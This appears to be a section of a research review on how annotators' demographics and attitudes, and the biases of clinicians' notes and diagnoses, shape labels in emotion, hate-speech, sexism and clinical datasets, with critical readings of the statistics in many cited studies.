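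### Annotators who resemble the author

Li and colleagues tested whether people are better at reading the feelings of authors like themselves. They collected 729 posts from 123 authors and assigned six annotators to each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. Annotators could choose any number of 27 emotions, or "neutral". Five language models from 2023 and 2024, since replaced by newer ones, labelled the same posts.

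The table compares the annotators' labels with the authors' own. Precision is the share of an annotator's labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the annotator also chose. The F1 score combines the two, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
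| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Kappa between annotators and authors ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Relief and realization were among the hardest to recognise, while anger, love and sadness were easier. Annotators did best when the text contained explicit wording such as "happy" or "thank you". They often misread replies from Reddit discussions, perhaps because they couldn't see the rest of the conversation. Some authors labelled a post "neutral" even though it contained clearly emotional language.

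The number of categories makes the mismatch look worse. If three annotators read a cheerful post and one chooses joy, one excitement and one amusement, no emotion has a majority and the combined label includes none of them. This may help explain why, for at least half of the posts, the majority label from the dissimilar annotators matched none of the author's emotions. When the researchers merged the 28 categories into seven, F1 rose to 0.47 for similar annotators and 0.45 for dissimilar ones. These scores are still low, so annotators weren't just confusing near-synonyms.

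When the researchers scored annotators individually, those who resembled the author had slightly higher average recall (0.39, compared with 0.35 for the others), but precision didn't differ significantly. There weren't enough posts to separate the effects of age, gender and race, so the study can't confirm the gender gap in enISEAR. The difference in recall also doesn't show that the other annotators relied on stereotypes, since someone of the author's age may know the same slang. Giving the language models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

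### Annotators' own age, gender and race

Other studies compare the labels that different groups of annotators give to the same material. If the labels differ, the choice of annotators affects the dataset, but without the author's own report, no one can tell which group is closer to the truth.

For *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) recruited crowdworkers in the US to rate 500 short clips of people talking on YouTube. Each worker received a random selection of clips, some as full videos and others as text, sound or pictures alone. The 886 workers who completed the task rated the speaker's sentiment from −3 (highly negative) to 3 (highly positive).

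Ratings rose by 0.0045 points for each year of the annotator's age, so a 60-year-old would rate a clip about 0.18 points higher than a 20-year-old. The annotator's gender made a difference of 0.066 points, and ethnicity had no significant effect by itself. These effects are small on a seven-point scale and were similar for text and the other formats.

Ding and colleagues also report that changing the mix of annotators could, in an extreme case, lower a classifier's measured accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Accuracy was 77.8% when they weighted the annotators by age and gender to bring the new labels as close as possible to the dataset's original labels, and 72.9% when they weighted them to make the labels as different as possible. When they matched the annotators to the US population, accuracy was 77.0%.

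The age effects that language models simulate may also differ from those of real annotators. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models labelled images with sadness and fear more often when told to answer as an older person than as a young one. The older annotators in the 2022 study, however, gave slightly more positive ratings. The two studies used different materials, so this comparison doesn't directly test the models' accuracy.

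In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) compared men and women annotators in four existing datasets. The only significant difference they found was in a sentiment dataset with more than 1,400 annotators, where men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women. Men and women agreed with the combined labels about equally well. Another dataset covered emotions in news headlines, but only three men and three women had labelled it, so the test could hardly have detected a difference.

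Few datasets allow such comparisons. Biester and colleagues wrote to the creators of 23 other datasets, and most of the 16 who replied had not collected information about their annotators. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) recommends that developers publish each annotator's labels, along with the annotators' backgrounds where they can do so responsibly.

### Bias without annotators

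Software can also treat a group more negatively when no annotator was involved. For *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), Díaz, Johnson and colleagues took 121 sentences about old age from a blog community of older adults and made a second version of each by replacing "old" with "young". Across 15 sentiment analysis tools, the "young" version was 66% more likely to receive a positive score.

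To look for the cause, the researchers trained a simple classifier on more than a million tweets. On a new set of 169 sentences, replacing "old" with "young" raised the share it labelled positive by 13.6 percentage points. After they removed every training tweet that contained either word, the difference fell to 1.2 points, or two sentences.

An automated process labelled these tweets by their emoticons, without any annotators reading them. The authors had presumably typed the emoticons themselves, so the labels are closer to first-party labels than to annotators' guesses. People who tweet about getting old may really be unhappy about it. The classifier appears to have learned that "old" is a negative word and applied this to sentences with a different meaning. A classifier's bias therefore doesn't prove that annotators were biased.

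### When annotators can see or hear the group

Stereotypes about an author can influence labels more easily when the author's group is obvious. Memon, Dhamyal and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting gender differences in perception of emotion in crowdsourced data*, asked 3,343 crowdworkers to rate the emotion in 17,600 short clips of speech from podcasts and television news. Women gave higher average ratings than men for how pleasant, intense and dominant the speech sounded. The speaker's gender, which annotators could usually hear, made no significant difference to the ratings from either men or women. But the speakers were saying different things, so a real difference in emotion between male and female speakers could have masked a bias.

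Studies of faces can control more of what annotators see. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) compares photographs of people whose cheeks and mouths show the same muscle movements. Annotators labelled younger people "happy" more often than older people, although the size of the difference varied between datasets and there were few photographs of people over 60. Annotators may have expected older people to be less happy, but Ding and colleagues cite research showing that older people's expressions are harder to read, which could also produce this result.

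Ding and colleagues cite a study by Plant and colleagues in which people typically rated women as sadder than men. None of the studies here shows that this kind of gender expectation changed the labels for written text. They show that annotators often misread authors, and the enISEAR results suggest that this happens somewhat more often with men. Both findings are consistent with stereotyping, but also with differences in how people write. If annotators are applying a stereotype, a warning in the guidelines might help, but if the text doesn't convey the feeling, they will need more context or a label from the author.

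## Surveys that link annotators' beliefs and backgrounds to their labels

Researchers working on hate speech and sexism have given annotators a questionnaire about their beliefs along with posts to label, then tested whether the answers predict the labels. The studies of emotion labels didn't ask annotators what they believed about men or women.

### Competence, warmth and hate speech

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for stereotypes in individual annotators, in a finished dataset and in classifiers trained on it. They used a psychological theory that people judge social groups mainly by their warmth and competence.

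In Study 1, 857 US adults used scales from 1 to 8 to rate a typical member of each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. Warmth was the average rating for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, and competence was the rating for intelligence alone. The participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, as hate speech or not. The instructions defined hate speech as language intended to attack a group's dignity by inciting violence or hatred.

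For each extra point participants gave a group for competence, they gave about 3% more hate labels to posts about that group. Their ratings of warmth had no significant effect. The competence effect is small, but it adds up to about 23% over the whole scale. If people who rated a group's competence at 1 labelled an average of three of the seven posts about it as hate speech, people who rated it at 8 would label about 3.7. Davani and colleagues suggest that annotators tend to ignore attacks on groups they consider incompetent.

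The posts were not typical. The researchers chose ones that had divided an earlier team of annotators, using the share of annotator pairs who disagree. For a post with $n_1$ hate labels and $n_0$ other labels, this is

$$d = \frac{n_1 n_0}{\binom{n_1+n_0}{2}}$$

If two annotators choose "hate" and one doesn't, two of the three pairs disagree and $d$ is 0.67. If all three agree, $d$ is 0. Annotators' opinions can affect labels most when a post is debatable, so the effect is probably smaller in an ordinary dataset, where many posts are clearly hateful or clearly harmless. Debatable posts have no agreed right answer, so the study can't show whether annotators with a high or a low opinion of a group labelled more accurately.

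The design is also correlational. Someone's politics might influence both their opinion of immigrants and their threshold for calling a post hateful, in which case changing the opinion wouldn't necessarily change the labels. Because participants rated the groups before they saw the posts, the questionnaire may have affected how they labelled.

### The Rasch model

Counting hate labels treats all posts alike, although some are much more hateful than others. Davani and colleagues therefore also used the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for tests. In its usual form, the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. In this study, no answer counts as correct, so the model predicts who will choose "hate":

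$$P(\text{hate}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_p - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_p$ is annotator $p$'s tendency to see hate speech, and $b_i$ is how hard it is to see post $i$ as hateful. If the two are equal, the chance of a hate label is 50%. The chance is 73% if $\theta_p$ is one unit higher than $b_i$, and 27% if it is one unit lower. The researchers fitted these values to the observed labels separately for each social group that the posts were about, so one person could have a high $\theta_p$ for posts about Jews and a low one for posts about communists.

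Each additional point of perceived competence was associated with a 0.07-unit higher tendency to give hate labels, while warmth again had no significant effect. For a post with a 50% chance of a hate label, that increase would raise the chance to just under 52%. This result isn't independent support for the first, because when everyone labels the same seven posts, the Rasch model gives the same tendency to any two people with the same number of hate labels. The model therefore mostly puts the counts on a different scale.

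The third outcome was disagreement with other participants. Each extra point of competence was associated with 25.2% lower odds of disagreeing about posts on that group. The paper's formula for this measure counts the people a participant agreed with, so the direction of the result relies on the written description. The association may follow partly from the first result, because if most participants considered these posts hateful, anyone who gave fewer hate labels would disagree with the others more often.

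### Majority labels and classifier errors

Study 2 examined the full collection from which the 56 posts came: 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained annotators, who were mostly young, educated and liberal. Davani and colleagues had no questionnaire answers from these annotators, so they measured stereotypes in the language instead. They used a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in Wikipedia, and calculated how close each group's name was to 192 words about competence and 184 words about warmth. "Man" scored highest for competence.

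Annotators disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as warmer or more competent. But the majority label was less likely to be "hate" when a post mentioned a group stereotyped as more competent, the reverse of Study 1. The researchers suggest that their trained annotators were more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or that Gab users attack those groups more often. If the second explanation is right, the two results don't conflict, because Study 1 compared how people with different opinions labelled the same posts, while Study 2 compared different posts, some of which may have been more hateful.

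For Study 3, the researchers trained three classifiers on this dataset: two based on the early language models BERT and RoBERTa, and a simpler one based on word counts. They trained each one 100 times on a random 80% of the posts and tested it on the rest. All three mislabelled more harmless posts as hate when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as colder or less competent. The BERT classifier flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual", but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". When the group was stereotyped as less competent, RoBERTa missed less hate speech, but the other two classifiers missed more.

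The classifiers may have made these errors because they learned to treat the word "bisexual" as a warning sign, not because of annotators' beliefs. Similarly, the sentiment classifier that Díaz and colleagues trained seems to have learned that "old" is negative. The researchers also measured errors against the annotators' majority vote, so a mistake that most annotators shared counted as the correct answer.

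### Racist beliefs

Links between beliefs and labels are much stronger when the questionnaire and the posts cover the same topic. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 US crowdworkers how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five used African American English, and five contained swearing. The workers gave their own opinions instead of applying a definition, then answered questions about their beliefs.

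The table shows how workers' gender and several of their attitudes correlated with their average racism rating for the five anti-Black posts. The last column gives the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in workers' average ratings that each factor can account for. These shares overlap because many of the attitudes are correlated with each other. The gender correlation was converted from the published difference, which is in another unit.

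| | Correlation with racism rating | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | 28% |
| Support for unrestricted speech | −0.47 | 22% |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 19% |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 8% |
| Being a woman (compared with a man) | 0.17 | 3% |

Black and white workers didn't differ significantly in their racism ratings, although Black workers rated the posts as slightly more offensive.

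The top result is partly circular, because the questionnaire on racist beliefs and the labelling task measure nearly the same judgement. The questionnaire covers denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and one of the posts reads "Where is white history month?" Someone who agrees with that complaint is unlikely to call it racist. The questionnaire therefore predicts the label well, but this doesn't tell us much about why people hold that view.

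Workers with more racist beliefs also rated the posts in African American English as slightly *more* racist, although the correlation was only 0.09. In a second study, 173 annotators labelled 571 posts, with six annotators per post. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, and annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. The same beliefs can therefore raise ratings for one kind of text and lower them for another, and an overall count of "toxic" labels could hide both effects. Contrary to what Sap and colleagues had expected, the annotators' own race made no significant difference to their ratings of the posts in African American English.

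They also compared the annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who had above-average racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the other annotators' ratings. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

### Attitudes to women

Sexist attitudes don't all affect labels in the same way. For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) recruited 43 crowdworkers in the UK to label 1,600 posts as sexist or not, with up to 23 labels per post. The workers also answered questions about three attitudes:

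- right-wing authoritarianism, which goes with cultural conservatism and traditional values
- social dominance orientation, the view that inequality between groups is natural or inevitable
- hostile neosexism, which includes opposition to policies that help women and the belief that feminism has put men at an unfair disadvantage

The table converts their results into odds ratios. A value above 1 means the group was more likely to choose "sexist", and a value below 1 means it was less likely.

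| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism, compared with moderate | 13.6 | 2.1 to 89 |
| High social dominance, compared with moderate | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.70 |
| High neosexism, compared with moderate | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.69 |
| Men, compared with women | 3.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that authoritarianism is associated with benevolent sexism, which sounds favourable to women but confines them to traditional roles. People who think women need protection may object to more posts about them, while people who are hostile to women may agree with a sexist post and see nothing wrong with it.

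The intervals are very wide because there were so few annotators. People with *very* high authoritarianism didn't differ significantly from the moderate group, which is odd if the attitude drives the labels. The contrast with gender is also weaker than it looks, because after a correction for multiple tests the p-values were 0.039 for each of the three attitudes and 0.073 for gender, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The annotators also barely agreed with one another (alpha = 0.02), so some of the differences may reflect how readily people used the "sexist" label, regardless of the post.

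Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, compared annotators with experts. They asked 109 US crowdworkers to each label 30 tweets from a set of 140 sent to women in public life. Two of the researchers had already labelled the tweets, and a third, an expert in discrimination and media law, had decided the final labels.

Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism labelled more tweets as hate speech (a correlation of 0.48) and matched the experts less often (−0.47). This fits half of the explanation Jiang and colleagues gave for authoritarianism. Hostile sexism correlated only weakly with either outcome, so this study doesn't support the other half. In Wessel and colleagues' 2026 experiment on guidelines, gender attitudes had almost no effect on labels.

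Agreement with the experts also varied with workers' politics. In the first half of the task, left-leaning workers matched the experts 70% of the time, compared with 63% for right-leaning workers and 58% for those in the centre. Right-leaning workers labelled 42% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 29% for left-leaning workers. Men and women matched the experts about equally often.

Matching the experts mostly meant being sparing with the hate label. They had marked 90 of the 140 tweets as not hateful, so a worker who never chose "hate" would have been right about 64% of the time, more often than the average worker in the centre or on the right. The workers who scored highest for moral integrity, a measure of how much people value acting on their principles, matched the experts *least* (−0.61), and they also used the hate label most. (Jiang and colleagues describe this result the other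 way round.)

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers. Several said they set their own views aside when the instructions gave a definition, partly because a client could refuse to pay for subjective answers. One said that without a definition he would use his own idea of hate speech. If these workers are typical, attitudes should predict labels best when the guidelines are vague.

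### Age, race and gender

Project teams more often know their annotators' age, race and gender than their beliefs. The evidence on whether these traits affect labels is mixed. Biester and colleagues found only one significant difference between men and women across four datasets. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, found more evidence of an effect using POPQUORN, a larger and more varied collection of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people who resembled the US population in sex, age and race.

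In one part of the project, 262 annotators rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. Black annotators gave higher ratings than other groups, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. Men's and women's ratings didn't differ significantly. Women gave emails slightly lower politeness ratings than men did (by 0.04 points), and people with degrees gave lower ratings than those without (by about 0.14). Annotators with graduate degrees also scored higher on a reading test.

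Pei and Jurgens also compared the offensiveness ratings with the comments' original scores, and found correlations of 0.66 for white annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. They infer that the original annotators were probably mostly white. But a sample that resembles the US population has many more white people than Black or Asian people, and average ratings from a larger group contain less random error. The white annotators' averages would therefore correlate better with the original scores even if all the groups had the same views.

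A more serious problem is that their statistical model accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not in how strict the annotators were. Each person rated about 50 comments, so a strict person gives about 50 high ratings. If the model treats these as independent, a few strict people in a small group can make the whole group look different. A similar problem affected the enISEAR labels, where five annotators judged each text.

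Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the offensiveness analysis. When they then added a term for each annotator's usual strictness, all the significant demographic effects disappeared. The table gives three of these effects, in points on the five-point scale.

| Comparison | Difference, original model | Difference, with annotator term |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, compared with Asian | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.16 |
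| Hispanic annotators, compared with Asian | −0.41 ± 0.08 | −0.40 ± 0.28 |
| Non-binary annotators, compared with men | −0.23 ± 0.06 | −0.23 ± 0.21 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The estimated differences hardly changed, but they became much less certain. For Black annotators, the 95% confidence interval now runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, which includes both no difference and quite a large one. So 262 annotators are too few to determine whether the groups rate alike, even with 13,000 ratings.

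### How much the text and the annotator explain

Maurer and colleagues also looked for effects on ratings in four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful language. They combined features of the texts, such as the number of slurs, with annotators' backgrounds and attitudes, and used a method that shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero. For the POPQUORN ratings, seven effects remained. Five were features of the text, and two combined a text feature with an annotator trait. For example, hateful words raised the ratings more among older annotators. No annotator trait had a clear effect by itself, and the same was true in a second dataset, on hate speech, even though that dataset included political ideology.

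This counts effects without measuring how much each one matters. The count also favours text features, because the POPQUORN model included 113 of them and only a few annotator traits.

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, measured the sources of variation in labels for 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. The variance was 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between annotators and 0.30 between languages, and the statistical model has a fixed residual variance of 3.29. Differences between tweets therefore make up 79% of the total variance, and stable differences between annotators make up 13%.

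In Mohammadi and colleagues' model of sexism labels, the residual accounts for about 8% of the variance (3.29 of 42.85). They wrongly attribute this share to demographics, whose effects the model estimated separately. Gender and age had no significant effect, but annotators in Africa were much less likely than those in Europe to label a tweet as sexist.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, give a better estimate because they looked only at differences between people labelling the same text, which removes the effect of the text itself. In three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of those differences, and in POPQUORN the maximum was 2.6%. Two annotators from the same group were hardly more likely to agree than two from different groups. The largest gap was 3.1 percentage points, while overall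 agreement was 63–71%.

### Group averages and individuals

These small shares help explain why researchers disagree about demographics. In a 2023 paper on annotation, Orlikowski and colleagues warned against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what a person thinks from the average of their group. They found no convincing evidence that adding demographic information helped to predict individual annotators' labels. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei, Jurgens and others trained language models to predict individual annotators' ratings. Giving the models an annotator's gender, age, race and education brought no significant improvement, but training them on that person's own earlier labels helped considerably. Pei and Jurgens had argued in 2023 that demographics matter.

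Both positions can be right, because averages hide individual differences. In an invented example, group A rates posts 0.2 points higher than group B on average, and individuals' ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. A randomly chosen person from A will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from B only 56% of the time. If you compare the averages of 100 people from each group instead, A's will be higher about 92% of the time, because individual differences largely average out.

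Wang and colleagues found that giving language models the annotators' demographic profiles barely changed their accuracy for individual labels (58.9% with the profiles, 58.7% without) but improved their predictions of average labels. When the researchers averaged the predictions for each group, the squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.230, and for the whole set of annotators it fell from 0.191 to 0.132. Part of this gain probably doesn't come from differences between groups, because the profiles also improved the models' estimates of how people in general would see a text, which shouldn't depend on who the annotator is.

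### Whom to recruit

Attitudes predict labels better than demographics when the questions are close to the subject of the posts. The best evidence comes from Sap and colleagues, who measured both in the same people and found that racist beliefs accounted for about ten times as much variation as gender. In one dataset analysed by Maurer and colleagues, the only annotator traits with a clear effect in all three samples were whether the person was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Asking about either is close to asking for the label again. Broader attitudes predict labels less well. In Study 1 by Davani and colleagues, perceived warmth had no significant effect and perceived competence had only a small one.

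Recruiting equal numbers of men and women won't balance annotators' beliefs about sexism or racism, because most of the variation in those beliefs is within each group. Demographic recruitment is more useful for measuring average differences between groups, but this takes many annotators. If a project assigns nine annotators to each comment in proportion to the US population, a typical comment will have only one Black annotator, whose label is weak evidence of Black Americans' views and will often be outvoted.

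Maurer and colleagues recommend asking many women from different backgrounds to label posts with slurs aimed at women. In one of their datasets, women seemed to give posts with words related to prostitution higher toxicity ratings than men did, but only for some kinds of text. A project could therefore assign its extra annotators to those kinds of text.

Selecting annotators by attitude would target beliefs more directly, but by choosing its annotators, the project would also be choosing its labels. It may not remove bias either. Sap and colleagues note that researchers found bias against African American English in some of the earlier hate speech datasets that used detailed definitions or recruited people with liberal views. A less drastic option is to recruit broadly, ask a few questions about relevant beliefs and publish the answers with the labels. Sap and colleagues' second study used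 only one question per attitude.

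## Clinical text: the writer of the note, the annotator and the diagnosis

Surveys of hate speech annotators measure the annotators' own beliefs, but a clinical note may also reflect the beliefs of the person who wrote it.

In an invented example, a woman goes to an emergency department with chest pain. The doctor writes "Anxious, insists pain is 9/10" and records a panic attack. A research team later wants labelled notes to train software that recognises heart problems. An assumption about women could enter this dataset in three places. The doctor may have written "anxious" and "insists" because the patient was a woman. An annotator may take the pain less seriously for the same reason. Or the team may skip annotation and use the recorded diagnosis as the label, which treats the doctor's judgement as the correct answer. Better guidelines for annotators would help only with the second problem.

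### What clinicians write

*Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) looked for bias in 1.85 million notes about nearly 46,000 critical-care patients at a Boston hospital. A program counted how many words in each note came from certain lists, such as words for emotions or parts of the body. The comparison between women and men accounted for the patient's ethnicity, the diagnosis and who wrote the note.

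| Type of word | Share of words, women | Share of words, men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 2.15% | 2.13% |
| Negative emotion | 1.41% | 1.39% |
| Body | 1.86% | 1.90% |
| Working through a problem | 4.67% | 4.63% |

With so many notes, even these small differences are statistically significant. But the average note has 271 words, so the gap is about one extra negative-emotion word in every 18 notes. Gender and ethnicity together explained less than 0.1% of the variation in each type of word.

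The word lists are also crude. "Pain" counts as a negative emotion, although in a medical note it is usually a symptom. In one note about a heart tracing, the program counted eight words as signs that the writer was working through a problem. Three of them were "lead", which in that note refers to the machine's wiring.

Markowitz considers bias the likely explanation because the results match earlier research on stereotypes in medicine. However, some of the women may really have been more anxious, and he acknowledges that clinicians may have echoed how their patients spoke. Whatever the explanation, the study is not evidence about annotators, because nobody labelled the notes, and there were no correct labels to compare with the word counts. If a doctor calls a patient anxious because of a stereotype, an annotator who marks the note as mentioning anxiety has labelled it correctly.

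Clinicians can also add loaded wording when they edit notes drafted by AI. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of such notes with the versions that clinicians approved. The share containing at least one stigmatizing term rose from 21.4% to 24.0% after editing. This study also matched words against a list, so it shows that clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them, but not that a patient's gender or race was the reason.

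*Words Matter* (2026) describes experiments in which clinicians who read a case description with stigmatizing language were more likely to have negative attitudes towards the patient. Annotators with clinical training may react the same way, and the note writer's assumption would then affect their labels even if they did not share it.

### Raters who know the clinic

Researchers who label therapy conversations seldom discuss their annotators' preconceptions. In *Scoping review on natural language processing applications in counselling and psychotherapy*, Laricheva, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 41 studies published up to 2021, six of which discussed label bias. Only three of the six were concerned with annotators (the review gives the number as two but describes three), and the others discussed problems with questionnaires. Eight of the 41 studies reported no measure of annotation quality,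 and at least three relied on a single annotator. In another review, *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, Straw and Callison-Burch (2020) found that one of 52 studies discussed annotators' possible biases.

*Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) is the most informative of the three studies. It used more than 1,000 recorded sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which aims to change unhelpful patterns of thinking. Twenty-eight experts with doctoral-level training had rated the sessions on 11 skills, such as setting an agenda, with 0 to 6 points for each. A total of 40 or more counted as competent.

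The researchers trained models to predict from a transcript whether the therapist had reached 40 points. They then gave the models background information, including the clinic, the type of patients it served and how far the therapist had got in training. This raised the average F1 score from 0.63 to 0.69.

The improvement could reflect real differences in quality, since some clinics may provide better therapy and therapists should improve with training. But the raters also usually knew the clinic and the therapist's stage of training. Flemotomos and colleagues note that raters may have favoured clinics with an exceptional reputation or marked therapists down for being at an early stage. In that case, the models may have learned to predict the raters' expectations. A small bias can change a label, because one extra point on four of the 11 skills raises a total of 36 to 40.

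Before they began, the raters had to show that they scored sessions consistently. In these trials, one rater in each group knew the background and the others didn't. Agreement was high, with an intraclass correlation (a measure for numerical ratings, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84, and Flemotomos and colleagues take this to suggest that the background information may not have influenced the raters. This is reassuring, but a single figure for the whole group could hide a small difference between the informed rater and the rest. Comparing their scores for the same sessions directly would be a better test.

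### Annotators who look for stigma

Some annotators look for signs of prejudice in what other people wrote. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (2025) describes software trained to detect language that affects how believable a patient seems. At least two reviewers read each of 2,337 excerpts. They counted "he insists he has stopped drinking" as relevant to credibility, but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which makes the patient sound demanding. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.87, and a third reviewer helped to settle disagreements. According to Medical Economics, the researchers then applied the software to 13 million notes and found that clinicians recorded doubts about Black patients more often than about white patients.

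The software was 92% accurate overall, but if the reviewers judged similar phrases differently for Black and white patients, it could have learned to do the same.

This could distort the results in either direction. Suppose a note says that a Black patient "claims he took his medication". An annotator who shares the writer's doubts may see nothing wrong with the phrase, so the dataset would understate the bias. An annotator who expects to find racism may be quicker to call the phrase stigmatizing than if the patient were white, which would overstate the bias.

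Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, reviewed nine studies and warn that the level of bias among annotators may drive the results. They call for more research describing annotators' biases, because life experience influences what people recognise as stigma. They also note that studies designed to identify bias didn't hide patients' race, often because race was a main variable in the analysis. But researchers can hide race from the annotators and still use it in the analysis.

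High agreement doesn't rule out shared assumptions among annotators. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026), three annotators with clinical expertise had an agreement of 0.86 (Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance) on the 100 passages they all labelled. All three may have learned to regard the same phrases as normal medical language. Barcelona and colleagues suggest that the people at risk of stigma should help to define it. In the plan for one project, *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* (2025), four annotators read each note. They include two experienced nurses, one white and one from a minority group, and a social worker with expertise in detecting racial bias.

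### Diagnoses as labels

Hospitals already hold millions of diagnoses, so using them as labels is much cheaper than paying annotators. But these labels also carry over any inequality in how doctors diagnose. Straw and Callison-Burch cite research in which doctors were more likely to diagnose personality disorder in women with symptoms of psychological trauma, and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in men with the same symptoms. As a result, personality disorders appear more common among women in medical databases than they really are.

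The share of a group $g$ with a recorded diagnosis depends on three things:

$$r_g = p_g s_g + (1-p_g) f_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of the group who have the condition, $s_g$ is the share of those people whom doctors diagnose with it, and $f_g$ is the share of everyone else whom doctors wrongly diagnose with it. Suppose that 20% of the men and 20% of the women at a clinic have PTSD. Doctors diagnose it in 90% of the men who have it but only 60% of the women who do, and wrongly diagnose it in 5% of patients of either sex who don't. The records will show PTSD in 22% of men and 16% of women, although it is equally common in both.

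A model trained on these records will tend to miss PTSD in women, and testing it on more records from the same clinic would hide many of the misses. The rates don't reveal the problem either. If doctors recognised 90% of cases in both groups but only 13% of the women had PTSD, the records would still show about 16%.

To tell the two situations apart, someone has to reassess a sample of patients without relying on the original diagnosis. Structured interviews are one option, because every patient answers the same questions. One study reviewed by Laricheva and colleagues used them to measure the results of therapy. The interviewer can still see who the patient is, so some of the original bias may remain.

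Treatment records raise the same problem. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (2024) used emergency department data from two countries, including the discharge notes of 21,851 patients who had arrived in pain. HealthDay's *Women Get Worse Pain Management, From Both Male and Female Health Workers* (2024) reports that women were less likely than men with similar complaints to receive painkillers. A developer who treated a prescription as a sign of severe pain would therefore underestimate women's pain.

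### Eleven consultants and 60 cases

Specialists judging the same case often reach different conclusions. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which psychiatrists' kappa for major depression was only 0.28. It also cites a study in which clinical annotators looked for pneumonia in written chest X-ray reports, with a kappa of 0.085.

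In one study, 11 intensive-care consultants (senior doctors) in Glasgow rated the same 60 cases from A, relatively stable, to E, severely unstable. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.38. Each case consisted of six numbers, such as the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and dose of adrenaline. The cases contained no text and didn't give the patient's gender or race, so gender and racial stereotypes can't explain why the consultants disagreed.

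Some of the disagreement came from the consultants' different standards. One consultant put two cases in category C and six in E, while another put 22 in C and one in E. Both seem to have applied their standards fairly consistently, because models trained on each consultant's labels could reproduce those labels relatively well.

The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels. They ran all 11 models on data from 2,600 other intensive-care patients. Half of the data was recorded in the hour before a patient left the unit alive, and half in the hour before a patient died. The average kappa between the models was 0.26, so the predictions depended heavily on which consultant's labels the model was trained on.

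Consensus labels didn't solve the problem. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants predicted only 25% of the outcomes correctly. Limiting the vote to the consultants whose labels were easiest for a model to reproduce raised the figure to 44%. A coin toss would have been right half the time, but the scoring put the models at a disadvantage because only an A counted as predicting discharge and only an E as predicting death, so every B, C or D was wrong. A consensus that avoids the extreme categories will do badly on this test, even if it describes reasonably well how ill the patients are.

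Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend checking how learnable each expert's labels are before taking a vote, but their other results give this advice less support. In a second test, the models used readings from the last five hours. In the version of this test with a less strict rule for turning the ratings into predictions, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one, and consultants with more learnable labels tended to have *less* accurate models (a correlation of −0.51).

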